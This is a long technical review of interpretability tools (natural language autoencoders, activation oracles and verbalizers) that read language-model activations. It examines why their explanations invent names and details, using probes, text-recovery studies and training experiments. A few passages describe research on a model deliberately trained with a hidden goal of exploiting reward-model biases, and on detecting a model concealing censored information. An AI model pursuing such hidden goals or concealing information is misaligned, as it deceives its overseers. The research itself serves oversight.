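An explanation that mentions only a loan and a book scores zero. In the retrained NLAs, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps, so the explanations do contain some details specific to their own text. But most of the rise came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49.

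### What the error rate leaves out

The judge marks predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation as "not assessed", and neither counts toward the assertion risk. A prediction can raise the assertion risk only when the explanation presents the predicted words as part of the text, as with "rabbit" in the couplet.

A risk of 76 to 93 percent therefore covers only an explanation's claims about the text, not everything in it. Some of the failed claims may still reflect information in the activation, like the name of the king, and some of the supported ones may have no bearing on what the model does.

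The choice of texts probably affects the rate of failed claims too. Lek and colleagues counted failed claims on the same sources they used for the classification questions, and one of these, the Jonn Hart source, is only twelve words long. An explanation can run to 150 tokens, and an NLA that has learned to write a full paragraph about every activation will struggle to fill one with supported claims about twelve words. The training documents were at least 128 tokens long. I would expect a lower rate on longer passages, but none of the published figures test this.

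Assertion risk also gives every claim the same weight. Denamganaï suggests measuring how informative a claim is by how rarely it is true. If $\mu(c)$ is the share of all activations that claim $c$ is true of, its informativeness is

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

"The model is processing text" is true of every activation and scores 0, while a claim true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9. Each would count as one supported claim in the assertion risk, so two NLAs with the same risk can differ greatly in how much a reader can learn from their correct claims.

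### Whether training adds false claims

The flat rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs seems hard to square with the rise that Lek and colleagues found in open models. Their most striking evidence is a correlation between the FVE and what they call a confabulation index. It was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. The index is

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

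where $R(t)$ is the assertion risk at training step $t$, $D(t)$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and step 0 is the end of the warm start. (This $I$ has nothing to do with Denamganaï's.)

Writing defects dominate the index because each part is measured relative to its starting value. If the risk rises from 72 to 80 percent and the defects rise from 0.7 to 1.5 per explanation, about the changes Lek and colleagues report, the index rises from 1 to 1.63. The risk contributes only 0.06 of that increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily in the Claude NLAs, so the index could correlate strongly with the FVE even if the rate of false claims never changed.

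Lek and colleagues also report the parts separately. In the second half of training, assertion risk and token coverage were up to 11 percentage points above their starting values. The disagreement is therefore between a flat rate and a moderate rise, a smaller gap than one would expect from the correlations.

A third study found a much steeper change. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, retrained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the NLA's claims about 1,000 new texts. The share of claims scored as correct about the text fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training. They call such claims "plausible" rather than "true" because "true" could suggest that the claims are also correct about the model's computation.

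They don't count writing defects separately in their score, but bad writing can still affect it because they told the judge to give nonsensical claims a 0. If training makes sentences more garbled, some claims will fail for that reason alone.

Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that the rate may not move in one direction throughout training. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and report that every evaluation improved in the first 100, including the accuracy of claims about the text, excluding forecasts and uncheckable claims. After that, some evaluations kept improving while others stalled or declined. A study that compares only the first and last checkpoints would miss such an early improvement.

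A difference between judges is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. A strict judge gives higher error rates than a lenient one, but each study used the same judge throughout each run, so the judge's strictness should not affect the trend unless it varies with something that changes during training, such as the writing. Lek and colleagues also used a different judge from Zhang and Turner, and a different model to write the warm-start summaries, yet both studies found a deterioration on Qwen2.5-7B.

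The target model may matter more. The rate stayed flat for Claude models, while the clear increases were for open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Among the released NLAs, those for the two largest models also have the lowest assertion risk, although the models come from different families.

Details of the training also matter. The released and retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B use the same layer, reach a similar FVE, and were scored by the same judge, but the assertion risk is 92.6 percent for the released NLA and 83.7 percent for the retrained one. That gap is almost as large as the biggest rise that Lek and colleagues found during training. For the released NLAs, half of the activations in reinforcement learning came from chats, whereas Lek and colleagues used only web text. The released and retrained NLAs also used warm-start summaries from different models.

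The mix of claims could also change during training. Zhang and Turner give the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64 percent for claims about themes, 28 percent for entities, and 24 percent for details. If an NLA with these rates initially made equal numbers of claims about themes and details, its overall accuracy would be 44 percent. If training then shifted the mix to one claim about a theme for every three about details, accuracy would fall to 34 percent, although the NLA would be no less reliable about either. Reconstruction could plausibly encourage this shift, since an explanation has to distinguish its activation from others on the same theme.

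For small open models, I think the evidence suggests that unsupported claims become somewhat more common over a long training run, possibly after an early improvement. For Claude models, the only evidence is Anthropic's finding that the rate stayed flat. To test whether the two behave differently, one judge could score checkpoints from both kinds of NLA on the same texts, counting themes and details separately.

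## Whether the detail is in the activation at all

When an explanation names the wrong war minister, the activation may hold no usable trace of the right name, or it may hold the name but the verbalizer failed to state it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto calls the first problem a storage gap and the second a readout gap. Researchers can close a readout gap by training a better verbalizer, but to get around a storage gap they need other activations or a different target model.

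### Telling the gaps apart

When a verbalizer gives a wrong name, its output doesn't show how much came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's own weights. Zhao and colleagues say question-answering verbalizers are especially hard to diagnose, because they extract the information and compose the answer in one step. Their own method, AVPO, first rebuilds the source text from the activation and then has a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text, so anyone can inspect what came out of the activation. They note that a failed reconstruction may still be caused by the model that did the rebuilding.

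A probe offers a second reading of the same activation. Suppose a researcher has thousands of passages that each name one of twelve officials. The researcher fits a probe to the last-token activations of most of the passages and tests it on the rest, where guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. If the probe picks the right official in 60 percent of the test passages and the verbalizer names him in only 20 percent, much of the missing information was there to read. With $p$ for the probe's accuracy and $v$ for the verbalizer's, the verbalizer's errors split as follows:

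$$1 - v = (1 - p) + (p - v)$$

A better probe could only raise $p$, so the storage gap accounts for at most $1 - p$ of the cases (40 percent here) and the readout gap for at least $p - v$ (also 40 percent).

This comparison works only if the researcher fits the probe from scratch, separately from the verbalizer, and checks it against a control. As his control, Dingeto scored his probes on activations from the wrong documents, which should give chance accuracy. The first result was 0.163, well above chance, because he had shifted the data by only one row. Neighbouring rows often came from the same document, so the "wrong" activation often encoded the same facts. When he shifted the data by half the dataset instead, the control fell to chance.

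### Specific facts in a released NLA's activations

Dingeto applied probes to the activations that the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B takes as input, using ordinary web text. At single token positions, the probes recovered specific facts with about 6 percent accuracy and gist with about 18 percent, corrected for chance so that 0 percent means guessing and 100 percent means always right. Accuracy on gist rose to as much as 50 percent when he averaged the activations over positions, but that average draws on far more input than the NLA receives, so the fair comparison is still between 6 and 18 percent.

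Dingeto concludes that the specifics missing from this NLA's explanations are largely absent from the activation. As evidence, he reports that the 6 percent hardly changed between layers 16 and 27 or across token positions, and that the NLA's reconstructor did no better than the linear probe.

He also took 316 false claims for which the true value was a single token and searched for that value with the logit lens. This technique applies the target model's final output step to an earlier activation and ranks every token in the vocabulary. The true value reached the top 50 in 0.6 percent of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1 percent at layer 27. A linear probe stayed between 4 and 6 percent throughout. However, the logit lens mainly reveals tokens the model is about to predict. A name from earlier in the text that the model is unlikely to predict next would rank low even if the activation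 held it.

A failed linear probe shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples, could not extract the detail. Suppose one number in the activation is close to 0 when a passage is set in Oslo, and either strongly positive or strongly negative when it is set in Bergen. A weighted sum with a single cut-off can't separate the two cities unless the number is squared first. A verbalizer isn't limited to weighted sums, so it could learn to read such a code. A probe can also fail because it has too few training examples, especially for names that occur in only a few web texts.

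These probes seem to have missed some of what the activations store. Their 18 percent accuracy on gist is low, given that explanations usually convey gist. Lek and colleagues' judge, which saw only this same NLA's explanations, answered 79 percent of its classification questions correctly. The tests differ, but the comparison is a reason to read the probes' 94 percent failure rate on specific facts as meaning that at most 94 percent of those facts are missing from the activations.

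However, linear probes are not an especially weak standard. When Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles on narrow tasks about a model's written reasoning, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. For such tasks, the activation may contain little that only a nonlinear reader could find. The result may not carry over to names and quotations.

### Stories with known contents

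Dingeto wrote templates for short stories and trained small language models on 120,000 stories made from them, in order to know exactly what an activation could hold. Each story fills five slots from fixed lists: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation from between the object and the activity. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation described her at a market with a mirror, later painting and finding a shell.

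By design, the activation does not contain the painting or the shell. The activity and the ending come later in the story, so the activation cannot reflect them. The NLA filled in these details as confidently as the others, but was right about them no more often than chance.

The model had already processed the text about the forest and the compass, but the stories never return to either, so carrying them forward would do little to help it predict what follows. The stories do repeat the name. A language model learns to keep information that helps it predict later text, and it can also retrieve details from earlier positions when needed. This is probably why many details fade from later activations in ordinary text too.

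The NLA also sometimes misstates details that the activation does store. A probe could fully decode one slot, presumably the name, yet the NLA stated it correctly in only 44 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the training run. The result was clearer for a second template, about a marketplace. Probes decoded some of its slots with 55 to 72 percent accuracy, but the NLA stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 5 to 10 percent of the time, given the lengths of the lists. By the formula above, the storage gap accounts for at most 45 percentage points of failure in any of these slots, and the readout gap for at least 29.

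These rates come from tiny models and fixed vocabularies, so they are weak evidence of how large the readout gap is in ordinary text. Dingeto did find a gap in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, after extra training that kept 64 chosen words readable by linear probes. When the probe was set to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer, about 80 percent of the words the probe reported were in the text, compared with 44 to 63 percent for the verbalizer.

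He then redesigned the verbalizer so that the chosen words were linearly readable from its internal state just before it began to write. Only 56 to 63 percent of the words it then stated were correct. The information had entered the verbalizer, and the errors arose between its internal state and its text.

### How much text one activation gives back

An activation may never lose a detail completely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different inputs almost surely produce different hidden states. They found no two inputs that produced the same state in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from hidden activations.

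The theorem is of little practical help to a verbalizer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that the main result covers the vector at the last token but treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision. Even a unique answer may be very hard to find. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this point about a simpler problem, in which the researcher has the last-layer vectors from every position instead of just one. If two passages differ only in the name of a war minister mentioned 800 words earlier, their final activations may differ very slightly. Someone who tried every possible name could find the match, but a verbalizer has to infer the name from the vector in one attempt. In practice, a storage gap therefore means that no realistic reader can recover the detail.

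Before AVPO, *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a trained reader can recover from a single activation. A small network converts the last-token activation into several vectors, and an otherwise unchanged language model writes out the passage from them. The network was trained on 640,000 Wikipedia passages. The reader recovered roughly half of the words in 16-token passages.

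They also trained readers for longer passages. Word overlap in the table combines the share of the original words that the reader recovered with the share of the reader's words that were in the original. Pair overlap does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. GPT-4.1-mini scored the entities and the topic. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tokens | Target model | Word overlap | Pair overlap | Entities | Topic |
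|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The exact wording disappears quickly as passages get longer, the entities more slowly, and the topic most slowly. The word overlap of 0.30 for the longest passages overstates how much of the wording was recovered, because any two long English passages share words such as "the" and "of". The pair overlap of 0.07 is a better measure. The entity scores are also inflated, because the judge gave partial credit for entities of the right general category, so a score of 0.39 does not mean that 39 percent of the names were right.

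Raw capacity does not limit recovery. Even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 1,536 numbers in an activation take up about 24,600 bits at 16 bits each, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 need fewer than 4,500. The activation could hold the whole passage, but the model does not need to store it in a form that is easy to read back.

The individual errors follow the familiar pattern of keeping the type of text but changing the specifics. Given a disambiguation page for the name Rob James that included a singer, the reader produced the same page for Mark Jones. It turned a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards into a list for the 80th.

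Sometimes a second method shows that the detail was in the activation. For a sentence about the actor Phil LaMarr, Rep2Text recovered almost every word. Vec2Text, an older method that Zhao and colleagues adapted for comparison, named him as David A. Smith and changed his date of birth. Since Rep2Text recovered the correct name, Vec2Text's error was a readout failure. For the Academy Awards list, Vec2Text gave the 59th, so both methods identified the kind of list but got the number wrong. When both methods fail, it is more likely that the activation lacks the detail, but this doesn't prove it.

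To rule out guesswork, Zhao and colleagues trained another version on activations paired with unrelated passages. Its word-level score was 0.09, compared with 0.48 for the properly trained version, so most of the recovered words depended on the activation. This control does not measure how many words a reader can fill in once it has the gist. For example, a reader that has recovered "Phil LaMarr" might supply his birthday without getting it from the activation.

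### When details score higher than gist

In the AVPO paper's main test, the question-trained verbalizers scored higher on detail questions than on gist questions. This may be evidence against a storage gap for details, but it could also come from how the questions were written. The detail questions often contain hints, like the one about the quiz, and the gist questions also require a lot of detail. For the text about the Directors Guild of America Awards, the reference answer to the gist question includes the date, the hotel and the host, so a verbalizer could score low on gist even if the activation stores the subject well.

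The same test provides evidence of a readout gap. For activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model trained to rebuild the text scored 43 out of 100 on the detail questions. After four more rounds of training, it scored 62. The activations had not changed, so the information behind the improvement must already have been in them.

The final scores may overstate the gain, because the same judge model also supplied the training reward. The overlap in proper nouns and numbers also fell gradually over those rounds. Zhao and colleagues think this is because later rounds favour meaning over exact names and numbers. The extra training closed part of the readout gap, but apparently not for the kinds of detail that verbalizers most often invent.

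### Other layers and more activations

A detail that is hard to read at one layer may be easier to read at another. In the Rep2Text experiments, the best layer depended on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entity score was 0.69 at layer 5, 0.75 at layer 15 and 0.69 at layer 30, while the topic score stayed between 0.88 and 0.91. For Gemma-7B, word overlap rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26, near the end of the model.

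In the AVPO paper, which used texts of up to 64 tokens, early layers were much harder to read, and recovery generally improved with depth. Verbalizers recovered emotional texts well from the middle layers onward, with little further gain. Recovery of news and scientific texts kept improving towards the last layers, especially on details. Wikipedia texts were among the hardest to recover at every depth.

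These differences between layers depend on how well a method reads the activation as well as on what the activation contains. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activation oracle did worse than at intermediate layers, while LatentQA and UAV held steady or improved. All three received the same vectors, so the oracle's decline must mostly come from failing to read information that was still in them.

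Reading several layers at once also helps. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results for Qwen3-8B at layer 22, about 62 percent of the way through the model, and better results when they gave the oracle five neighbouring layers.

The number of token positions had a larger effect in one of their tests, where the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens. Invented details also decreased roughly linearly as the oracle received more positions.

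The obvious explanation is that the reasons for changing course were spread over many tokens, so the last activation lacked information that the model as a whole had. But fifty activations also reveal much of the text, so the oracle could have reconstructed the text and answered from that. With activations from about 20 tokens, the oracle matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did better. That lead suggests that the activations supplied something beyond the text, though an average score of 2.10 out of 5 is still poor.

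### Which errors each gap explains

Information missing from the activation fully explains errors about text that comes after it, except where the model could have predicted that text. It is also the most likely explanation for invented quotations and for wrong names in explanations of long passages. Evidence from probes and from text recovery supports this, and no reader has yet reliably recovered such details from a single activation.

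When an explanation gets the subject itself wrong, as when an oracle answered a question about melting ice cubes by talking about hens' eggs, it is more likely that the activation held the right subject and the oracle failed to read it. A trained reader can usually recover the topic from one activation, even after 256 tokens. The oracles that made these mistakes were given tasks unlike their training data, which would make them worse at reading activations without changing what the activations held.

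It is harder to tell whether the activations contain the names of the ten fictitious patients. Their sentences average 31 tokens, and Rep2Text recovers many entities from Wikipedia text of that length, yet no verbalizer got more than 9 percent of the names right. The verbalizers were not trained on clinical notes, so they may have missed names that were there. The names also come at the start of the sentences, about as far as possible from the last token, so its activation may not contain them. A probe would help distinguish these explanations if it were fitted to tell the ten patients apart by name and tested on sentences with the same age, sex and complaint but different names.

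Neither gap explains why a verbalizer writes a false name instead of leaving the name out. Before its preference training, Zhao and colleagues' AVPO model got none of the patients' names right, but it invented one in only 6 percent of cases. The activation oracle got almost none right and nearly always invented one.

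## Where the invented detail comes from

When a verbalizer can't read a king's name from an activation, it usually writes a name instead of "a Korean king", because nearly every description in its training data includes specific details. Whoever wrote those descriptions had the text itself, so they rarely needed to write "unknown".

### Five possible kings

Suppose an activation makes it certain that a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty but leaves five possibilities for which king the passage mentions. Among training passages with similar activations, 40 percent mention the first king, 20 percent the second, 20 percent the third, 10 percent the fourth, and 10 percent the fifth. (These numbers are made up.) Every training description names the king.

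Supervised training makes the reference descriptions as probable as possible. If $p_i$ is the share of passages that mention king $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability the verbalizer gives to his name, training minimises the average loss

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

This is smallest when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. An ideally trained verbalizer therefore ends up with the same split of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 percent, and sampling at temperature 1 draws names in those proportions. The first king comes up 40 percent of the time and is right in 40 percent of those cases. Adding up all five kings gives the chance of a correct name:

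$$0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$$

A sampled explanation gets the dynasty right every time and the king right 26 percent of the time. Always writing the most likely name would get the king right 40 percent of the time, and no method can do better without extracting more information from the activation. If an explanation contains three independent details as uncertain as the king's name, sampling gets all three right less than 2 percent of the time.

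Now suppose the verbalizer gave half of its probability to "an unnamed king", which would halve the probability of each name. Since no reference description contains the phrase, the loss would rise by $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every such passage, and further training would teach the verbalizer to stop using it. If one description in ten left the king unnamed, the verbalizer would learn to leave him unnamed one time in ten.

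The verbalizer's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. It might give one name a probability of 99 percent when the activation holds the king's name in readable form, and 40 percent when it doesn't. But the reader sees only the sampled text, and "the text mentions Jungjong" looks the same in both cases.

Real verbalizers are far from ideally trained, but some of their errors look like this. The explanation of the sentence about Jonn Hart gave three different versions of his real name, as one might expect if the verbalizer drew repeatedly from many weakly supported names. For the arithmetic test, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* lists four problems with the answers −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When the researchers asked about the number the model was going to produce, the oracle answered "the number 10" for all four. If the activations give an oracle no usable information about the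 result, the most likely number is the same for every problem. The correct number may still have ranked high among the oracle's alternatives, but the researchers did not test this rigorously.

### Descriptions written with the text at hand

An NLA's verbalizer first learns to name specific details from Claude Opus 4.5's warm-start summaries, each of which it must reproduce from a single activation. Opus is prompted to give the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what that model must be "thinking about" where the passage breaks off.

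Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted Opus to imagine a hypothetical model's internal processing rather than write a plain summary, so that the verbalizer would start out with roughly the kind of text they hoped to get from it later. They accept that this introduces unknown biases. To limit them, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, where Opus would also have had to guess how an assistant persona works. They did not study the effect carefully.

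The prompt also includes the instruction "Be specific and precise" and an invitation to quote examples from the text. Words such as "often" and "typically" are suggested only for uncertainty about what the hypothetical model would predict. Opus has no access to the activation, so it cannot mark the details that the activation lacks.

The sample summary of the passage on Korean court history gives the date of the arrests, November 15, 1519, and quotes two section headers, "Jo will become the King" and "What is their crime?" The verbalizer has to produce all of this from an activation partway through the word "Joseon". That activation may well not hold an earlier header in readable form, because the next few words hardly depend on it. If it doesn't, the verbalizer can learn only that explanations of such texts tend to quote a header, and which headers are likely. The explanation of the carrot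 couplet likewise had a "Foolish poetry!" header and quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

Measurements taken right after the warm start support this account. In Zhang and Turner's NLA, most claims were already wrong at that point, before the reconstruction reward had any influence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning probably does not directly encourage confabulation, because the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat. Their argument is weaker for the open models in which the rate rose, but the warm start seems to account for most of the false claims in those models too.

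Training on questions and answers has the same mismatch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example from the LatentQA data. A user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response, the assistant agrees, and the user asks whether there is a thought-provoking idea it would like to discuss. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the reference answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". But the assistant has not yet presented a paradox, and nothing in the conversation shows that the user has become curious. An activation could plausibly reveal the subject, but the rest of the answer is a guess about how such a conversation would go, and the verbalizer learns to write such guesses.

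Zhao and colleagues had a language model write the training questions for the verbalizers in the patient test. The prompt called for detail questions about "one concrete fact, action, constraint, or relation in the text", with answers that the text supports. The team did not separately verify that the questions were answerable, and even a perfect check against the text would not have shown whether the answer was in the activation. The three verbalizers trained on these questions invented most of the patients' names, whereas the answers given without context contained no invented names. This suggests that the verbalizers learned the habit from training, because a language model does not have to invent a name when asked for one.

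The context-prediction examples that make up most of an activation oracle's training are even stricter, because the correct answer is always the exact words next to the activation. Models trained this way can keep predicting context even after they are trained on another task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to write out the tokens before an activation, then trained them to answer questions. On one test, the versions trained on two or three million examples of the first task tried to write out the preceding text instead of answering the question.

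When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded a verbalizer for true claims and penalised it for false ones throughout training, its explanations became vague and hedged. The usual training recipes don't discourage definite claims in this way, and Zhang and Turner tested a warm start that encourages them.

### Starting an NLA on false summaries

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents instead of the original 100,000. They varied only the summaries used for the warm start. If reinforcement learning made explanations faithful to the activation, it should have removed any false details the summaries introduced.

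In the simplest test, the researchers ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. It disappeared from all of them within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. The researchers point out that explanations were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence repeated for every activation uses some of those tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

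They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One summary compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage also faded quickly, falling to 9 percent of explanations within 100 steps and 0.6 percent within 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations still contained the name, but neither expressed enthusiasm for Carthage, and one was about Carthage College.

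For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the features that matter for predicting the next words, and then to write related but entirely false nonsense. One passage advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that "barley" would come next in a list of seven grains, but it correctly gave "wheat" as the last word. Claude almost always got the ending right, despite the instruction to make every statement false.

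The researchers compared the resulting NLA with the one they had trained on ordinary summaries, using the same judge model to score the accuracy of both NLAs' claims about the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

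After reinforcement learning, the NLA that started on false summaries had nearly the same reconstruction score (FVE) as the other NLA, but 99.3 percent of its claims about the texts were still wrong. Its accuracy had improved a little during reinforcement learning, but the other NLA was still about eleven times as accurate.

Reinforcement learning removed the added Carthage sentence because it was the same for every text, but kept the false claims because they varied with the text. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about textile workshops and another kind about library catalogues, the reconstructor can learn which kind of claim goes with which kind of text. Zhang and Turner suggest this as one explanation for the high FVE.

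They also suggest that the few correct statements, especially the one about the last token, may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. In a side experiment, they kept only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the passage. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 780 in the main runs. Both accounts could be right, and neither requires the names or quotations in an NLA's explanation to be correct.

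The two NLAs' explanations can look similar. One test passage was about strength training and broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". Both explanations were about exercise and rehabilitation and gave "exer" as the last fragment. The NLA with false summaries wrongly described the passage as being about a book, and the other quoted a sentence it had invented. Zhang and Turner found the second explanation more plausible, but nearly all the details in both were wrong.

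The researchers also mention a result they can't explain. At the end of the warm start, the verbalizer predicted the false summaries about as well as the ordinary ones, with prediction losses of 1.43 and 1.39. The example of the five kings suggests a possible reason. If a verbalizer can't read a detail from the activation, the true detail may be about as hard to predict as a plausible false one. However, much of the loss probably comes from style and word choice, which could make the two figures similar anyway.

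These results come from one small, fairly old model and a small training set, and nobody would deliberately use false summaries in practice. They are still strong evidence that the warm start influences how often an explanation is true, and that the reconstruction reward does not necessarily correct a bad start. An NLA's claims are therefore hard to treat as independent of the model that wrote its summaries. For example, if Opus tends to overstate how much a language model plans ahead, an NLA could inherit this tendency, provided the overstatements vary from text to text.

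### What the verbalizer already knows

A verbalizer can also fill gaps with facts it learned before it received any activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers reveal anything not available from the input text. They call information privileged if one can get it only from the model's internal state and not, for instance, by prompting the model.

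The first tests came from earlier work and covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For example, when the input mentioned the United States, the verbalizer received the target model's activations and a question about the currency, and the correct answer was the dollar. As a baseline, the same language model received the input text and the question but no activations.

LatentQA was right 64 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six kinds of fact, the same as the baseline. On Ministral-8B-Instruct it scored 61 percent to the baseline's 68. Patchscopes did much worse, with 38 percent on Llama and 27 percent on Ministral, even though it usually got credit if any of its many attempts contained the answer.

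A verbalizer can therefore pass these tests by recovering "United States" from the activations and supplying "dollar" itself. The tests can't distinguish this from reading "dollar" in the activations. To test whether recovering the input is enough to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to turn activations back into text. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text, and it also averaged 64 percent when the text was recovered from activations at every position. The activations therefore contain enough of the input for LatentQA to work this way, but the results for individual kinds of fact differed, so this does not prove that it does.

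In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer and the target model different knowledge. When the verbalizer had facts that the target model lacked, it used them to fabricate answers. Suppose the input mentions a woman named Alice, and only the verbalizer has learned which country she comes from. If it names the country, its answer could be true of Alice but wrong as a description of the target model.

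This is hard to detect because the verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, so a correct answer could come from either. A verbalizer from a different family would make the source clearer, but Li and colleagues found that this barely works so far. Ministral, trained to read Llama's activations, got between 0 and 20 percent right on the six kinds of fact, while Llama reading its own got between 41 and 84 percent.

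In one of Anthropic's tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained on documents about a made-up University of Oxford study. The study listed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The team built an NLA from this version of Haiku, so the NLA's initial weights already contained information about the study, although the texts they used to train the NLA did not mention it. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?"

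The name could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA's training drew out knowledge the target model held. There is some support for this, because NLAs at a later layer often mentioned the specific biases but never mentioned reward models. Earlier research had also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. If those NLAs started from the same weights, the weights alone can't explain the difference between layers.

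However, the layer comparison is better evidence that the activation contains the general idea of reward-model bias than that it contains the name "Oxford". The activation could contain only the idea that the model is exploiting a known bias, and the verbalizer could add "Oxford" from its own weights. The name would then be correct because both models had learned from the same documents. A verbalizer that had learned from different documents could have named a different university.

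### Answers without any activation

Leaving out the activations is a simple way to find out how much a verbalizer can answer on its own. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes such a test with Qwen3 models, which have information about topics that the Chinese government censors but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The researchers used prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked oracles whether the model was hiding information.

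The oracle detected censorship in five of nine cases with activations and in seven of nine without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the text of the conversation also detected it in five. The oracle did equally well with and without activations only on the topic of the Uyghurs.

Nine cases are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse. The author thinks that training on varied questions partly removed the restrictions Qwen had learned, so the oracle more readily revealed information already in its weights. The result does show that a correct and apparently revealing answer can come entirely from the oracle's weights and the wording of the question. Someone who ran the oracle only with activations could easily have mistaken the five successes for evidence that it had found hidden knowledge.

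### How a question invites an invention

An oracle can use information in the question to form its answer even when it gets little from the activation. The question about Alice's country, for example, implies that she has one and that the answer is the name of a place.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an extreme example with a question about electronic locks. The oracle's answer is about the name "C4YOURSELF" and has nothing to do with locks, but it has the form of an answer to a "why" question, with a choice and a reason for it.

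In the same set of tests, simple rewordings of the question also moved the scores by up to about 10 percent in either direction. One version was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another asked whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The second version suggests a possible reason, which an oracle can confirm without finding it in the activation.

In the ice cube problem, the oracle invented a different detail for each question. When the researchers asked what information the model was missing, the oracle answered with the number of fish caught on the first day. When they asked what the model was uncertain of, it gave the number of fish in the pond, and when they asked about alternatives, it gave the hens' eggs. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives the full wording of these questions for a larger test, and each ended by telling the oracle to answer "not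 sure" if the answer was no. This instruction allows an oracle to avoid inventing a detail, but its influence is weak compared with that of a million training examples that mostly have definite answers.

A controlled test in the same work shows how easily a question's wording can sway an oracle's answer. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then asked the oracle about missing information on 54 short stretches of the model's reasoning that contained no sign of whether the problem was complete. When the problem was complete, the oracle's answers still reported missing information 59 percent of the time.

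When the researchers put the same words into the model's reasoning about an incomplete problem, the oracle reported missing information in 57 percent of cases. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs, so it seems to have responded almost entirely to the question and the nearby words. The rate rose to 78 percent when the model reasoned freely about an incomplete problem, but the model was then expressing its confusion in words, which the oracle could have picked up from the activations.

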